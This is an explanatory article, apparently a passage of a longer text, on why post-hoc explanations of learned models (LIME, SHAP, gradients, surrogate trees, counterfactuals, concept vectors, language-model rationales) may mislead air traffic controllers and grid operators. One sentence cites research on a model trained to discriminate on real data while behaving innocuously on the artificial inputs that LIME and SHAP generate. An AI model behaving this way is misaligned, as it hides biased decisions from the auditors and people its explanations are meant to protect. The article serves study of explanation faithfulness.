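# Why it is hard to explain a learned model's decisions to experts in aviation and energy operations

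## What an explanation must do in a control room

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of models too complex to read directly. It matters in aviation and electricity supply because researchers and companies are building neural networks and other learned models to advise air traffic controllers, pilots, grid operators and power plant staff. In most of these designs, the system proposes an action, called an *advisory*, and a human accepts, changes or rejects it. That person usually knows a great deal about aircraft or power flow and very little about the model. Most available explanations are *post-hoc*, meaning that engineers train the model first and then apply a separate method to explain its decisions. Such an explanation can misdescribe the model, or describe it correctly in terms an expert cannot use.

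### Two decisions

For example, a controller might be watching two airliners at the same altitude. One is flying east at 480 knots and is 40 nautical miles from the point where their routes cross. The other is flying north at the same speed and is 44 nautical miles from that point. A learned system recommends turning the northbound aircraft 10 degrees left.

The controller knows that aircraft must stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives this minimum for its simulated exercises. The radar shows positions and speeds, and from these the controller or a trajectory tool can work out the *closest point of approach*, the smallest distance the two aircraft will reach if they continue as planned. If r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other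 and v is their relative velocity, the closest moment comes at t = −(r·v)/|v|², and the distance at that moment is |r + vt|. Here the distance is 2.8 miles, a little over five minutes from now. The left turn increases it to 8.0 miles, because the northbound aircraft then passes well behind the other. The controller can therefore establish that the advice is good without knowing anything about the system that produced it.

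Air traffic controllers in a busy sector have little time to consider an explanation. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed controllers, one of whom wanted any explanation at least two to three minutes before the conflict alert goes off. The controllers also ranked eleven possible reasons for wanting an explanation. Most ranked first the need to know whether the advised resolution was safe, which the interviewers had described in terms of closest approach and safety margin, though with eight people the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. An unsafe resolution can bring the two aircraft closer than the separation minimum or send one of them towards a third, while an unnecessary turn wastes fuel and requires a radio call.

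Grid operators face a different problem. Current heats a power line, so each line has a thermal limit. The *line loading* is the current divided by that limit, and a line is overloaded when its loading is above 1. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that a persistent overload may end in disconnection. The power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload too. Suppose a line's loading is 1.04 and a learned system recommends a *topology action*, which means switching connections at a substation so that power takes another route.

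In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid, describe the operators receiving this advice as highly trained engineers with a deep knowledge of their own area. Learning a different area can take them months. They mostly look for remedies by hand and validate the one they choose in a simulation tool. For the switching advice, a power-flow calculation will give the loading of every line after the change.

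An explanation must also cover whether the grid would withstand a further failure. Grid engineers require *N-1 security*, meaning that the grid stays within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. If two identical lines, each able to carry 200 megawatts, share a flow of 300 megawatts, each is loaded to 0.75 of its capacity. If one fails, the other has to carry all 300, which is 1.5 times its capacity. A switching action can therefore relieve an overloaded line but leave the grid in a state where a single failure would cause a worse overload. An explanation that mentions only the relieved line omits this risk, which is what the operator most needs to know.

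Control rooms also work on a different timescale. RTE's operators had forecasts in five-minute steps over a few hours. Switching is quick, but starting up a power station can take hours, so an operator who hesitates over the switching advice may lose the slower alternative. Operators also cannot simulate every alternative. A substation with two busbars (the common conductors to which lines attach) and eight connected elements already allows 2⁷, or 128, distinct arrangements, and a region has many substations. It is much easier to test the proposed action than to test whether it is better than the alternatives. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) also argues that operators restoring supply need to know why an action is preferable to its feasible alternatives. In the system it proposes, language models choose among feasible actions and a power-flow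 calculation tests each plan before execution. That test shows that a plan will work, which is a large part of what an operator wants to know, but it doesn't show whether the plan is better than the alternatives.

### What a learned model is

The engineer who wrote a conventional conflict-detection program can point to the line that contains the formula for closest approach, but a learned model has no such line. According to the 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a training algorithm processes examples, a cost function measures how far the model's outputs are from the expected ones, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. In reinforcement learning, which researchers often use for air traffic and grid advisers, the model acts in a simulated environment and receives rewards or penalties based on the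 results.

A neural network's parameters are mostly weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Even a small network with 200 inputs, two layers of 256 units and ten outputs has about 120,000 parameters.

Anyone with access can read these numbers, but training rewards only good outputs, so no particular number has to stand for the closest point of approach or for the line that would overload after the next fault. Information about such things may be spread over hundreds of units, each of which also responds to other features of the input. The model may equally have learned a regularity in its training data that gives good answers most of the time but that no expert would call a reason. EASA (2026) describes the consequence for oversight in a summary for Asian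 and Pacific aviation authorities: a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process, and engineers may be unable to describe that behaviour fully through requirements, as they do for ordinary software. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) treats the resulting opacity to controllers as a limit on where such models can be used at all.

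### Four properties of an explanation

People who call an explanation "good" may mean any of four things. *Fidelity* is how closely it matches what the model computes; many papers call this faithfulness. *Intelligibility* is how well the intended reader can understand and use it in the time available. *Plausibility* is how convincing it looks, whether or not it matches the model. An explanation is *checkable* if an expert can test its claims against domain knowledge, instruments or a simulation before acting.

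The left turn shows how much these can differ. Suppose the model did not use the geometry. In its training recordings, northbound flights on this route nearly always turned left because their destination lay to the north-west, so the model learned to recommend a left turn for flights on that route. A designer could attach any of the following invented explanations to the advisory.

| Explanation on the screen | Fidelity | Intelligibility | Plausibility | Checkable |
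|---|---|---|---|---|
| A printout of all 120,000 weights and every multiplication | yes | no | no | no |
| "The model prefers left turns on Tuesdays" | no | yes | no | no |
| A heat map of the sector with no key, brightest at the crossing | no | no | yes | no |
| 400 predicted coordinates from a separate program | no | no | no | yes |
| "A left turn raises closest approach from 2.8 to 8.0 miles" | no | yes | yes | yes |
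| "Flights on this route usually turn left" | yes | yes | no | yes |

The printout is true but contains no claim about aircraft that a controller could test. A trajectory tool can verify the coordinates in seconds, although nobody can take them in at a glance.

Most controllers would choose the fifth explanation, and its figures are all correct, but it gives a false account of how the model decided. Suppose that the next day the distances are reversed, with the northbound aircraft 40 miles from the crossing and the eastbound one 44. The model again recommends 10 degrees left because the route is the same. This time the northbound aircraft would have crossed first, so the turn takes it back towards the eastbound one and reduces the closest approach from 2.8 miles to 2.4. A controller who recomputes the distance will catch the error, but one who has concluded from a hundred sensible explanations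 that the system reasons about geometry may not bother. The sixth explanation is unconvincing, so it would have raised suspicion on the first day. A faithful explanation gives some warning of where the model will go wrong next, while checking protects only one decision at a time.

Procter and colleagues showed controllers a simulated sector run by Hawk, an agent that follows hand-written rules and highlights the aircraft it treats as a risk. Hawk is not a learned model, and its highlights come from the rules it acts on, so there was little doubt that they were faithful to how it works. In one case it had highlighted an aircraft because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the catch-up speed was only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". At that speed the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes. They concluded that Hawk was overcautious, so the explanation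 worked by giving experts grounds to disagree. But when Hawk kept steering a flight that a competent controller would have released to its own navigation, they could not tell why.

Fennedy and colleagues give a contrasting example of a conflict tool that reports "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes" without showing its internal logic. A controller can check that message against the radar but cannot judge how accurately it reflects that logic.

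Researchers who score their explanations often measure plausibility. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), an optimisation program decides which grid measurements to restore first and a language model writes the rationale. The evaluation compares these rationales with ones that humans wrote from the program's budget allocation, zone scores and observability status. Close agreement would show that the text resembles what a person would write from the same outputs, but it would reveal little about how the program weighed one plan against another.

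### Who reads explanations

EASA names four groups who need explanations for different purposes. An operator needs to know whether to take the recommended action now. A developer needs to know where the model goes wrong and what in the data or training caused it. A certifier needs to know whether the evidence supports approval for the declared conditions of use. After an incident, an investigator has to reconstruct what the system received, what it put out and how the crew or controller responded, which is why EASA also asks for recorded data in its concept paper.

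EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by who needs the explanation. *Operational* explainability serves the end user during the work. *Development* explainability, which the concept paper also labels "development & post-ops", serves everyone else. EASA reasons that developers, certifiers and investigators all want a very detailed view of the system's inner function. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* counts three kinds, rather than the two in EASA's text, because it treats the post-operational readers separately.

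Detail that helps one reader can hinder another. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent with an inspector that lays out each aircraft's plan step by step. The paper reserves the inspector for training and validation because it would burden the controller in routine operations. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2026), Meske, Brenne and colleagues found the same mismatch in healthcare. In their example, a recommended dosage change comes with scores such as age +0.12 and kidney function +0.15. The scores show how the algorithm decided, but the practitioner wants to know why the recommendation makes sense. They propose that generative models write explanations in the practitioner's own terms, but acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is an open problem.

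Whether a controller wants an explanation can also depend on the situation. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight controllers. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports afterwards, but seven wanted none when they already agreed with an advisory.

EASA's concept paper defines explainability as the capability to give a human "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on "how an AI/ML application produces its results", with appropriate detail and timing. "Understandable" and the conditions on detail and timing correspond to intelligibility, and "reliable" comes nearest to fidelity. The paper tests relevance separately, by whether the receiver can use the explanation to assess if the decision or action is appropriate, which is close to checkability. The definition does not include plausibility, and EASA notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase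 the user's trust. The definition is guidance, and EASA is still revising it. In June the agency put out a further issue of the paper for comment, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026).

### Two gaps

The definition requires information about how the system reached its result, while the test of relevance requires help in judging whether the result is right. An explanation can fail the first requirement because it may not match the model, as when the screen showed geometry as the reason but the model had used the route. It can fail the second because the model may not match the physical world, as when the model relied on a pattern learned from old recordings instead of the motion of the two aircraft. Marot and colleagues warn about this second mismatch. An assistant works on learned representations of reality, not on reality itself, so it and the operator may interpret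 the same situation differently. Each added layer of modelling can increase the mismatch. EASA calls a learned model that replaces a physical calculation "another step away from reality", and an explanation drawn from a simpler imitation of that model is one more step away.

Measuring the first gap requires access to the model but no knowledge of aviation or power. An expert can measure the second with instruments, simulation and experience, without access to the model. Operators are equipped only for the second, which limits what expert review can establish, though many authors rely on it. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of such methods for power systems, holds that domain experts must validate explanations to confirm that they are meaningful in grid operations. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), written for a simulated replica of UK airspace, requires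 agents to explain their plans with enough "accuracy and fidelity" and relies on human assessments of planning for the evidence. Experienced controllers can recognise a bad plan, but they cannot see whether the agent arrived at it in the way the display suggests, unless the agent executes the displayed plan itself. When an explanation seems wrong to an expert, it may be a poor account of a sound model or an accurate account of a faulty one, and the expert cannot tell which from the control desk.

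## How explanations are computed from a finished model

Most post-hoc methods start with a single decision. An engineer changes the inputs, reruns the finished model and records how the output changes. The methods differ in which input changes they make and how they summarize the results.

An invented example from the grid shows most of these differences. An area exports the wind power it does not consume, so the flow on its export line equals wind output minus load (ignoring losses and other generators). A learned model estimates this flow from three measurements: wind, load and flow. Model A returns the flow measurement unchanged. Model B subtracts load from wind and does not use the flow measurement. On an ordinary day, the *baseline*, wind is 200 MW, load is 150 MW and flow is 50 MW. Today wind is 400 MW, load is 100 MW and flow is 300 MW, and both models return 300 MW. Their outputs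 are the same in every physically possible state, so no one could tell from an archive of correct measurements which model a training run had produced.

### A simple model fitted around one decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME is based on the idea that a simple model, such as a weighted sum with a few terms, may approximate a complicated one near a single input even if it cannot do so for all inputs.

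LIME first translates the input into components a person would recognise, such as words, patches of an image or, here, the three measurements. It then generates many variants of the input by removing components at random, runs the model on each variant, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. Finally it fits the simple model to these weighted results, and the fitted coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, the explanation of the decision at input x is

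ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the original model, G is the set of simple models that the designer allows, πₓ is the weighting by resemblance, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For a decision tree Ω could be the depth, and for a weighted sum the number of non-zero weights. L is the misfit between the two models:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The sum is over the variants. Here z is a variant as the model receives it, and z′ is the same variant written as a list of which components are present or absent.

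Ribeiro and his co-authors present the first formula as a trade-off between fidelity and interpretability. Adding terms to g can reduce the misfit L but increases the complexity Ω. In their experiments, they set Ω to zero for explanations with up to K components and to infinity for longer ones. The designer therefore decides how many reasons an explanation may contain, and the fitting procedure reduces L as far as it can within that limit.

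Model B shows how the limit on an explanation's length can cause error. Here, "removing" a measurement means setting it back to its baseline value. The model's output is 50 MW, plus 200 MW if today's wind is present, plus 50 MW if today's load is present. With K = 2, LIME can reproduce this exactly. With K = 1, it keeps only wind, and if all variants count equally, the best fit is 75 MW, plus 200 MW if today's wind is present. That gives 275 MW for today, but the model returned 300 MW. More samples would not remove this 25 MW error, because it comes from the limit on length.

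Some models are so nonlinear, even for inputs close to the one being explained, that no weighted sum describes them well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating how far the sum departs from the model on the sampled variants and showing the user the result. This estimate would be useful on an operator's screen, although it measures agreement only on artificial variants and depends on how the designer defined similarity to the original input.

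An expert can check whether the listed reasons ought to matter. In one of the LIME experiments, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, but the explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which any reader could see have nothing to do with either topic. The grid example is harder to check because wind, load and flow are all sensible reasons for a high export. Even an engineer who knows the area perfectly has to trust that LIME has identified the reason the model used.

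### Sharing out the difference

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP on this rule. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and a reference output. If there are d inputs and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are known, the share of input i is

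φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

When the inputs are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the average change in the output at the moment input i is revealed, taken over every possible order of the inputs. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that only this rule has four properties together: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and the shares of a sum of games are the sums of the shares. The rule uses every possible set of inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each added input. Three inputs give eight sets and twenty give about a million, so software for larger models usually samples them. Tree ensembles are an exception. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong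 and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact values for them quickly.

SHAP is closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one sets the complexity term to zero and uses one particular weighting. Without that term, nothing keeps the explanation short, so a model with 200 inputs gets 200 scores. A designer who displays only the largest five makes the same trade-off as LIME, but after the scores are computed.

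The formula also does not define what it means for an input to be unknown, and a model that expects three numbers cannot run on two. The simplest solution is to replace each unknown input with its baseline value, regardless of the values of the other inputs. For the export line, this gives eight combinations (all figures in MW).

| Inputs at today's value | Wind | Load | Flow | Physically possible | Model A | Model B |
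|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 150 | 50 | yes | 50 | 50 |
| wind | 400 | 150 | 50 | no | 50 | 250 |
| load | 200 | 100 | 50 | no | 50 | 100 |
| flow | 200 | 150 | 300 | no | 300 | 50 |
| wind, load | 400 | 100 | 50 | no | 50 | 300 |
| wind, flow | 400 | 150 | 300 | no | 300 | 250 |
| load, flow | 200 | 100 | 300 | no | 300 | 100 |
| all | 400 | 100 | 300 | yes | 300 | 300 |

In model A, the output jumps from 50 to 300 MW whenever the flow measurement changes, and nothing else has any effect, so flow is credited with all 250 MW. In model B, today's wind adds 200 MW in every order and today's load adds 50 MW, because load has fallen by 50 MW and the model subtracts load, so flow is credited with nothing. The two models give the same output today and would do so in any state the grid can reach, but an operator would see two different explanations.

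Each explanation is correct about its own model, but six of the eight rows describe physically impossible states. With wind at 400 and load at 150, for example, the line must carry 250, but the second row lists 50. The models disagree in all six impossible rows and agree in the two possible ones, so the explanations differ only because of states that cannot occur.

That matters little for models as simple as these, whose formulas hold everywhere. But a neural network's training examples contained no such states, so they did not constrain its output there, and the attribution may rest partly on arbitrary numbers. Sarpong and Commey also describe an attack that exploits this weakness, in which researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data but behave innocuously on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate.

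The impossible rows can still be useful, because the control system can report those states when a meter fails, even though the grid cannot be in them. If the flow meter sticks at 50 while the line carries 300, model A will return 50 and model B will be unaffected. An operator who suspects that meter would want to know which model is running.

### True to the model or true to the data

*Conditional* Shapley values avoid the impossible states. Unknown inputs no longer return to a fixed baseline. The method averages over the values they usually take when the known inputs are as they are today:

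v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose that wind and load vary independently around averages of 200 and 150 MW. If all we know is that wind is 400 MW, the expected flow is 250 MW. If all we know is that load is 100 MW, it is 100 MW. If we know that the flow is 300 MW, the output is 300 MW whatever the wind and load. Any two measurements determine the third. Wind comes first in a third of the orders and raises the expected output from 50 to 250 MW. It comes second, after load, in a sixth of the orders and raises the expected output from 100 to 300 MW. In the other orders it adds nothing, because the flow is already known. Wind's share is therefore 200 × (1/3 + 1/6), or 100 MW. The same method gives shares of 25 MW for load and 125 MW for flow.

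These figures are the same for both models because the method never evaluates a state in which the models differ. For each model, the method therefore attributes half of the 250 MW to inputs that the model does not use, which are wind and load in model A and flow in model B.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether SHAP should use the conditional average or treat the inputs as independent. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional average but, because that is hard to compute, approximated it by assuming that the inputs are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the approximation is the right definition. They considered a model with two inputs that always have the same value. The model reads only one of them, but they showed that the conditional method gives half the credit to the other. They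 distinguish a quantity in the world from the number entered into the program, and they want to explain what the program does with the number. Wind and flow, for example, are related in the world, but a user can change one number without changing the other. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to this approach because testing a model on input combinations that never occur in real data can produce implausibly large attributions.

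Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the purpose of the explanation. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to average values, starting with the highest ranked. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from independent replacement, so that ranking was the better guide to the model. They then simulated patients' responses to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes as the true causes. Here the conditional ranking found more of the true genes, because the model had picked a few genes from correlated groups and the conditional method spread the credit across each group. In another test, the conditional method gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not use it.

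An operator who asks why the system gave this advice is in the same position as the loan applicant. Power-flow software already describes how the grid behaves, but the operator lacks information about the model. This favours independent replacement, which is also the default in recent releases of software such as TreeSHAP, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Sarpong and Commey recommend also discussing the conditional version when one input is a function of others, as flow is here.

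The conditional version also takes a lot of computation because it needs an estimate of how all the inputs vary together. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this requirement as its disadvantage. In the gene experiment, this estimate took Chen and colleagues six hours on a laptop, even for a linear model. On a grid, the relationships between inputs also change whenever a line goes out for maintenance or a new wind farm connects. If windy hours in the area also became hours of high load, the conditional attributions would change even if the model stayed the same.

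*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers an alternative for cases where someone can state which inputs cause which. The method sets an input to today's value and adjusts only the inputs it affects. Here, an engineer can state that wind and load determine flow. Setting the wind to 400 therefore raises the flow as well, but setting the flow does not change the wind. The table compares the three versions, again assuming that wind and load are independent.

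| Version | Model A (wind, load, flow) | Model B (wind, load, flow) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | 0, 0, 250 | 200, 50, 0 |
| Conditional | 100, 25, 125 | 100, 25, 125 |
| Causal | 100, 25, 125 | 200, 50, 0 |

The causal version distinguishes between the models. It still attributes 100 MW to wind in model A, which is defensible here because wind affects that model's output through the flow. It also requires a causal diagram, which a power engineer can check.

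Chen and colleagues suggest instead building models whose inputs are independent from the start. If the designer removed the flow measurement, wind would get 200 and load 50 under every version. This is hard to do on a real grid because the laws of circuits tie each flow to many others. Operators also value redundant measurements because they reveal faulty ones.

Every row of the table adds up to 250. An operator can check that sum, and can check today's measurements and the baseline against the instruments, but neither check helps to choose between the rows. The operator has to trust the treatment of unknown inputs, and there are many possible treatments. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) list seven in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* and leave out the causal version as impractical for fast production systems. To produce explanations within milliseconds, they train a second network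 to predict the Shapley values in one step. Control room operators with little time might need the same shortcut, and would then also have to trust the second network.

### Slopes and heat maps

Gradient methods use the model's internals. The engineer computes the slope of the output with respect to each input, ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a neural network this takes one backward pass, so it is very fast. For images the result is a *saliency map*, which colours each pixel by the size of its slope.

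In model B, the slope is +1 for wind and −1 for load, but load's SHAP score is +50. The slope for load is negative because adding one megawatt to the current load would reduce the export. The SHAP score is positive because load has fallen from its baseline, which has increased the export. An operator who mistakes one number for the other will get the direction of the effect wrong.

Slopes also fail where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. If f were an alarm score and x the severity of an overload, the saliency map would show the overload as almost irrelevant when it had driven the alarm score close to its maximum.

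*Integrated gradients* is a method that corrects this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the alarm score, the method returns the full 0.993. For the export line, it gives the same attributions as independent replacement without evaluating the model on impossible rows, because every point on the straight line between the two real states also satisfies the export equation. Few physical relationships are linear, though, and with a curved one the straight line would also pass through impossible states.

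The result depends on where the path begins. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1). Let x₁ stand for a line being out of service and x₂ for high wind, and suppose that an overload occurs only when both are present. If the path starts from a day with neither, each gets half the credit for the overload, but if it starts from a day when the line was already out, the wind gets all of it. An operator could reasonably want either comparison, and needs to know which one the display shows.

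An expert can check whether the bright area of a heat map is in a sensible place. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, classifies this as a test of plausibility. It treats fidelity, which concerns whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels, separately. The paper compares two kinds of heat map for a network that looks for lesions in synthetic mammograms, where the position of each lesion is known. Maps from a method that disables parts of the network and records the effect on the output overlapped the lesions much better than maps from a method that extracts the dominant pattern of activity. The comparison shows which map would look right to a radiologist, but not whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels. A controller looking at a highlighted patch of airspace has no way to determine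 that either.

### Trees that imitate the model

LIME fits a simple model around a single decision. An engineer can instead fit one, usually a decision tree, to the learned model's behaviour as a whole. The engineer collects many operating states, records what the model does in each, and trains a tree to predict the model's answers from the inputs. This tree, called a *surrogate*, is a set of rules that a person can read from top to bottom. Researchers have distilled a grid-switching controller into a simpler model in this way. The tree's depth measures its complexity, as Ω does in LIME. A deeper tree can follow the model more closely but takes longer to read.

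Suppose the export model triggers a warning when its output exceeds 250 MW. If the tree may use all three measurements, it needs only one rule, which is to warn when flow exceeds 250 MW. This rule reproduces both models without error in every possible state, but it misstates which inputs model B uses. Perfect agreement on real data therefore doesn't show that the tree uses the same information as the model, and the difference would appear if the flow meter failed.

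If the engineer withholds the flow measurement, the tree has to approximate wind minus load with rules about one input at a time. The rule "Warn if wind is above 375 and load is below 125" never gives a false warning, but it misses a state with wind at 450 and load at 150, where the export is 300. Adding more rules makes the approximation closer but never exact.

Experts can examine rules more thoroughly than any other form of explanation. A grid engineer can question each threshold in a decision tree, run the boundary cases through a power-flow program and find the missing warning described above. These checks show whether the tree is sound. If the tree only explains the model, the engineer still has to trust that the two agree, and an average agreement of, say, 97% does not show whether the other 3% of cases are harmless or are the rare emergencies. If the tree replaces the model and makes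 the decisions itself, that problem disappears, although the tree may perform worse than the model.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. To find one, a program searches for the input x′ that is closest to the actual input x and lies on the other side of the decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) giving the other decision

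For model B, the warning disappears once wind minus load is no more than 250. This can be achieved by lowering wind output to 350, raising load to 150, or changing both, to a wind of 375 and a load of 125. If d is straight-line distance, the combined change is the closest, but if d counts the inputs changed, the two single changes tie for closest. For model A, the search lowers the flow measurement to 250 and leaves wind and load unchanged, which is another impossible state. The designer can rule out such answers by requiring that x′ satisfy the export equation.

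Counterfactuals have an advantage in fidelity because a claim such as "with wind at 350 there would have been no warning" can be checked by running the model once more. Operators could do this themselves if their tool allowed it. They could also judge whether the change is feasible, since wind farms can reduce their output on request but a city's load is harder to move. They would still have to trust the quality of the search and the choice of this counterfactual over all the others that would also have reversed the decision. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues include a version of SHAP that takes its baselines from a counterfactual search, and they describe it as high in variance and demanding to compute. A counterfactual also describes only one point on the decision boundary and does not explain how the model reached its answer on either side.

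### Concepts the expert already uses

The methods described so far explain a decision in terms of the model's inputs, but experts often think in concepts that are not inputs, such as "converging traffic" or "insecure if one more line fails". Concept-based methods look for these concepts inside the network. The best known is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

An engineer gathers examples of a concept, perhaps a few hundred grid states in which the loss of one line would overload another, and a similar number of states without that property. The engineer runs them all through the network and records the activity of one internal layer. A linear classifier trained to separate the two groups gives a direction v in the layer's activity space that corresponds to the concept. The sensitivity of a decision to the concept is the slope of the output along that direction, ∇h(a) · v, where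 a is the layer's activity for that decision and h is the rest of the network. If the slope is positive for most of the states in which the network recommends switching, the engineer reports that the concept counts in favour of switching.

Concept-based explanations come closer to the expert's own vocabulary than the other families do, and the expert can choose the concepts and inspect the examples. But the direction found in the model's activations reflects whatever separates the two groups of examples. If most of the insecure states came from winter evenings, the direction may represent high demand, even though the screen will still label it "insecure". An operator cannot detect this during a shift, but a developer can look for it by testing the direction on insecure states from summer nights.

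### Scores turned into sentences

Designers increasingly add text to the numbers. In the fraud-review software that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested, analysts saw a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons derived from them. A language model can write more fluent explanations. The designer computes the attribution scores, gives the largest to the language model with some background about the domain, and asks for an explanation in the operator's terms. Researchers have tried this for voltage control on power grids.

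Each step can make the text a less accurate description of the model. Given the scores for model B, a language model might write, "Strong wind and low demand have raised exports from 50 to 300 MW," which matches those scores. Given the scores for model A, where flow accounts for all 250 MW, it might well write the same sentence, because high exports from a wind-rich area usually mean strong wind. An operator who checked the sentence against the instruments would find every detail correct, even though it misdescribes what model A used.

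Meske and colleagues treat this freedom as an advantage. They list a preference for "contextual plausibility over exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate" among the features that distinguish their generated explanations from conventional ones. They also ask who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect explanation informs a serious decision. As a modest safeguard, a control room could display the scores beside the text so that the operator can at least see when a sentence has no score behind it, although the scores would still be as uncertain as the method that produced them.

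### Baselines and forecasts

Changing the baseline can reverse an explanation even when the calculation is correct. So far, the explanations of model B have used an ordinary day as the baseline and attributed most of the difference to wind. Suppose the designer instead uses the same hour yesterday, when wind was also 400 MW but load and flow were both 200 MW. The difference to explain is now 100 MW, all of it attributed to load. The operator reads "strong wind" with the first baseline and "low demand" with the second, for the same model output.

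Two explanations of the same decision can both be correct if they compare it with different baselines, so the display has to name the comparison. Sarpong and Commey list ten things that anyone reporting attributions should disclose, including the baseline and the treatment of absent inputs. Lago and colleagues propose a card for each explanation method that states its intended audience, its assumptions and the conditions in which it fails. Developers and certifiers could use such documents to check much that operators must take on trust. Even a short label such as "compared with this hour yesterday" would help operators.

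Forecast inputs are harder to check than measured ones. Many advisories concern the next few hours, so the model's inputs include predicted wind and load or, in air traffic, the predicted paths of aircraft. An attribution might assign 200 MW of the expected flow to a forecast of 400 MW of wind at 18:00. At 16:00, no instrument can confirm the 400 MW. The operator can compare it with another forecast or with the size of recent forecast errors, and can use the simulator to see what would happen at 320 MW. If the wind turns out to be 320 MW, the advice may have been wrong even though the explanation was faithful to the model. The forecast often comes from a separate learned model, and attribution methods applied to the advisory model do not explain why the forecasting model predicted 400 MW.

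Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that the gap between model and world remains even when the model predicts well and the explanation is faithful. Tests of prediction and faithfulness do not examine the mechanism in the world, so making these tests stricter does not help. The missing evidence has to come from established theory or experiment. Grid operators and controllers have such theory in their simulators, but it does not cover the weather behind the forecast.

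## What theory says about short explanations of complex models

LIME's objective requires the designer to balance how closely an explanation matches the model against how long the explanation is. Better algorithms can improve this tradeoff, but for some models no algorithm can avoid it, because a short text cannot hold enough information to describe what the model does.

### What a hundred words can settle

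Suppose a learned system recommends one of 16 headings in each of 1,000 traffic situations, and knowing its recommendations in 999 of them doesn't help predict the last. Specifying one heading out of 16 takes 4 bits, since 2⁴ = 16, so specifying all 1,000 recommendations takes 4,000 bits. If each word of an explanation carries 10 bits, which corresponds to a free choice among about 1,000 words, a 100-word explanation carries 1,000 bits. It can therefore specify at most 250 of the recommendations. A reader who guesses the other 750 will get about 47 right.

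Better wording does not help, because there are 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of advice and only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. On average, each text must represent 2³⁰⁰⁰ different sets. If some errors are allowed, the standard formula for lossy compression shows that an ideal 1,000-bit code could match just under half of the headings. But the reader would not know which headings were correct, and would need a codebook with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries to decode the text.

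Real traffic situations are related, so a phrase such as "pass behind the aircraft that reaches the crossing first" covers many of them. How much the limit on short explanations matters in a control room depends on how many situations such phrases cover.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026) proved a general version of this limit in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They showed that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the model performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to the model's behaviour. Each condition needs a mathematical definition.

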